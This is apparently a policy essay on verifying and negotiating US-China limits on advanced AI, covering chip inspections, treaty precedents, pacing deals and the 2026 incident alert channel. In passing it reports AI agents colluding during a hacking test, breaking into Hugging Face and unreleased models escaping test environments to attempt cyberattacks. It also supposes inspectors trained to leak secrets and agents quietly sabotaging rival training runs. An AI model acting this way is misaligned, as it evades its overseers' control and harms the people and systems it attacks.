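Inspectors inside a data centre could check its declared number of chips without looking at every one. If a site had declared 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere, inspectors who asked to see 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They could also look at the cables, since training a large model requires very fast connections between thousands of chips. Checking cables would be less useful for detecting a recursion, which would consist largely of finished models doing research and, from the outside, would look much like models serving customers.

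Neither government would let the other's experts read its best code. An AI inspector might solve this problem. It would examine the code inside a sealed facility, answer yes or no to each agreed question, and then be erased. A thousand such answers could carry about as much information as twenty words of text. That is too little to reveal a model, which may consist of trillions of numbers, but it might be enough to reveal one good idea.

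Both countries would also have to trust the inspector. Whoever trained it might have taught it to overlook certain things or pass on secrets. OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate during the hacking test of July 2026, so a sealed facility would need much tighter isolation than that test had.

Nuclear inspectors solved a similar problem when checking compliance with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a simple device that measured the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI has no equivalent test, because researchers cannot yet examine a model's workings and reach a conclusion about its dangers that every expert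 would accept.

However, even a mediocre inspection could change a decision. Suppose it passes 90% of harmless projects but also 30% of dangerous ones. If a government initially thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival's project is decisive, a pass lowers that to 57%. With the other figures in the case for striking unchanged, the expected benefit of an attack falls to 40 and the government should wait. But if the project fails the inspection, the government's estimate rises to 97%. Inspection would therefore prevent some attacks and encourage others, unless the country that failed had time to fix the problem.

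### How two arms-control treaties worked and ended

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which MAIM's supporters cite as a model, limited each superpower to defending two sites. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one, with no more than 100 interceptors. Each country checked the other's compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them.

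In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials insisted that it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 they admitted the breach and agreed to take it down. Even though the radar was found early, the dispute took six years to settle, and an AI project could be finished several times over in that period.

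Neither country built a nationwide missile defence while the treaty was in force. Both added thousands of nuclear warheads during its first decade, so agreeing to stay vulnerable did not end the arms race. The United States left the treaty in June 2002, after giving the required six months' notice, because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. The next day Russia withdrew from START II, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defences.

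An agreement between Washington and Beijing to leave their AI projects exposed could end the same way. If Russia or a criminal group began attacking data centres, the Americans would want to protect them, whatever they had promised China.

The Open Skies Treaty let its members inspect one another's territory by flying unarmed aircraft over it at short notice. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, but Nikita Khrushchev rejected it as a form of spying. NATO members and former Soviet-bloc countries signed the treaty in 1992, and it came into force in 2002. Every member could examine the cameras beforehand and buy copies of the photographs. The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, good enough to recognise a tank but too coarse to reveal many of its secrets.

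Members of the Open Skies Treaty completed more than 1,500 flights. The United States already had better pictures from its satellites, but many of its allies did not, and governments could discuss the shared photographs openly. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia followed in December 2021.

AI inspectors would need something like those cameras, which everyone could test and which recorded only the necessary detail. Finding an acceptable level of detail would be harder with AI, because a few lines of code can matter more than a building full of chips.

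Speed is another difference. The ABM Treaty took two and a half years to negotiate. If AI capability doubled every three months, it would increase about a thousandfold in that time. Leicht and Singer warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. Negotiators would probably do better to limit things that change slowly, such as chip factories and power supplies, than to try to define which models are dangerous.

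### Bargaining over the pace

In autumn 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for the most advanced AI work to slow down, after several unreleased models had escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Americans might support a slowdown, since an AP-NORC poll that josefely quotes found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. But rivals may overtake a company or country that slows down alone.

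In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Goldstein propose that the United States threaten "throttling" to bring about a pacing deal, in which both countries would slow down. They argue that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

An invented example shows why both the threat and the terms of a deal matter. Suppose China values racing freely at 50, racing while the United States throttles it at 30, and a fair pacing deal at 40. China should accept the deal if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the United States will throttle it otherwise. If the deal would instead keep China second for good, and China values that at 25, it should refuse even if it is certain to be throttled.

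A pacing deal could make an attack less tempting by creating the slow shift in power that Mazarr expects to happen anyway. But until there is a deal, the threat of falling further behind each year might give the Chinese government more reason to sabotage American projects soon.

Chip controls are the obvious tool for slowing Chinese AI, and Washington has been tightening them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Renting had given Chinese developers far more computing power than the Horinger campus had, so the new limits could hurt them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also noted that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was still allowed to buy, as it tried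 to develop its own. The United States can gain less by withholding its chips if China wants fewer of them.

The United States can also lose its leverage. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and thinks a middle path is more likely. Trading chips for farm purchases would leave Washington with less to offer for a slowdown, but China gains nothing by making concessions if Washington will never lift the controls.

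Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, thinks safety talks should be kept well away from the economic contest. Each side should learn enough about the other's fears and how it is managing the danger to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. She notes that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has already warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain the country. An explicit threat of throttling would seem to confirm this. Her approach is better suited to exchanging warnings about accidents, which both sides want anyway. It gives China little reason to accept a damaging slowdown, so the Americans would probably need to offer something in return for one.

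### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The talks so far are closer to Thorbecke's approach. At a meeting with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. He kept chip controls out of it, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their summit in Washington a few days later. The two governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China still called it AI in its own announcement (*U.S. And China Vow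 Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

None of this limits what either country may build. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep people in control of them.

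The incident channel could still be valuable. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory by themselves, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an immediate warning might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. For this to work, officials must know when to call and someone must answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In mid-November 2026 the governments still had not announced who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

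Regular contact could also weaken the belief that war is coming anyway. In the earlier argument for waiting, an attack became worthwhile for leaders who already saw a 9% chance of war, because it raised that chance only to 10%. If talks lowered their estimate to 5% and an attack would still raise it to 10%, the attack's expected loss would rise from 3 to 11, well above its expected benefit of 4. But if regular contact made crises easier to contain, minor sabotage could also seem safer.

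Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Relations were outwardly warm, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that friction over chips continued and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

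The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 declaration, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, AsiaOne quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and later only to "major" operations. An AI agent that quietly corrupted a rival's training run might not count as a major operation, and the rival would have no way to check whether a person had approved it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
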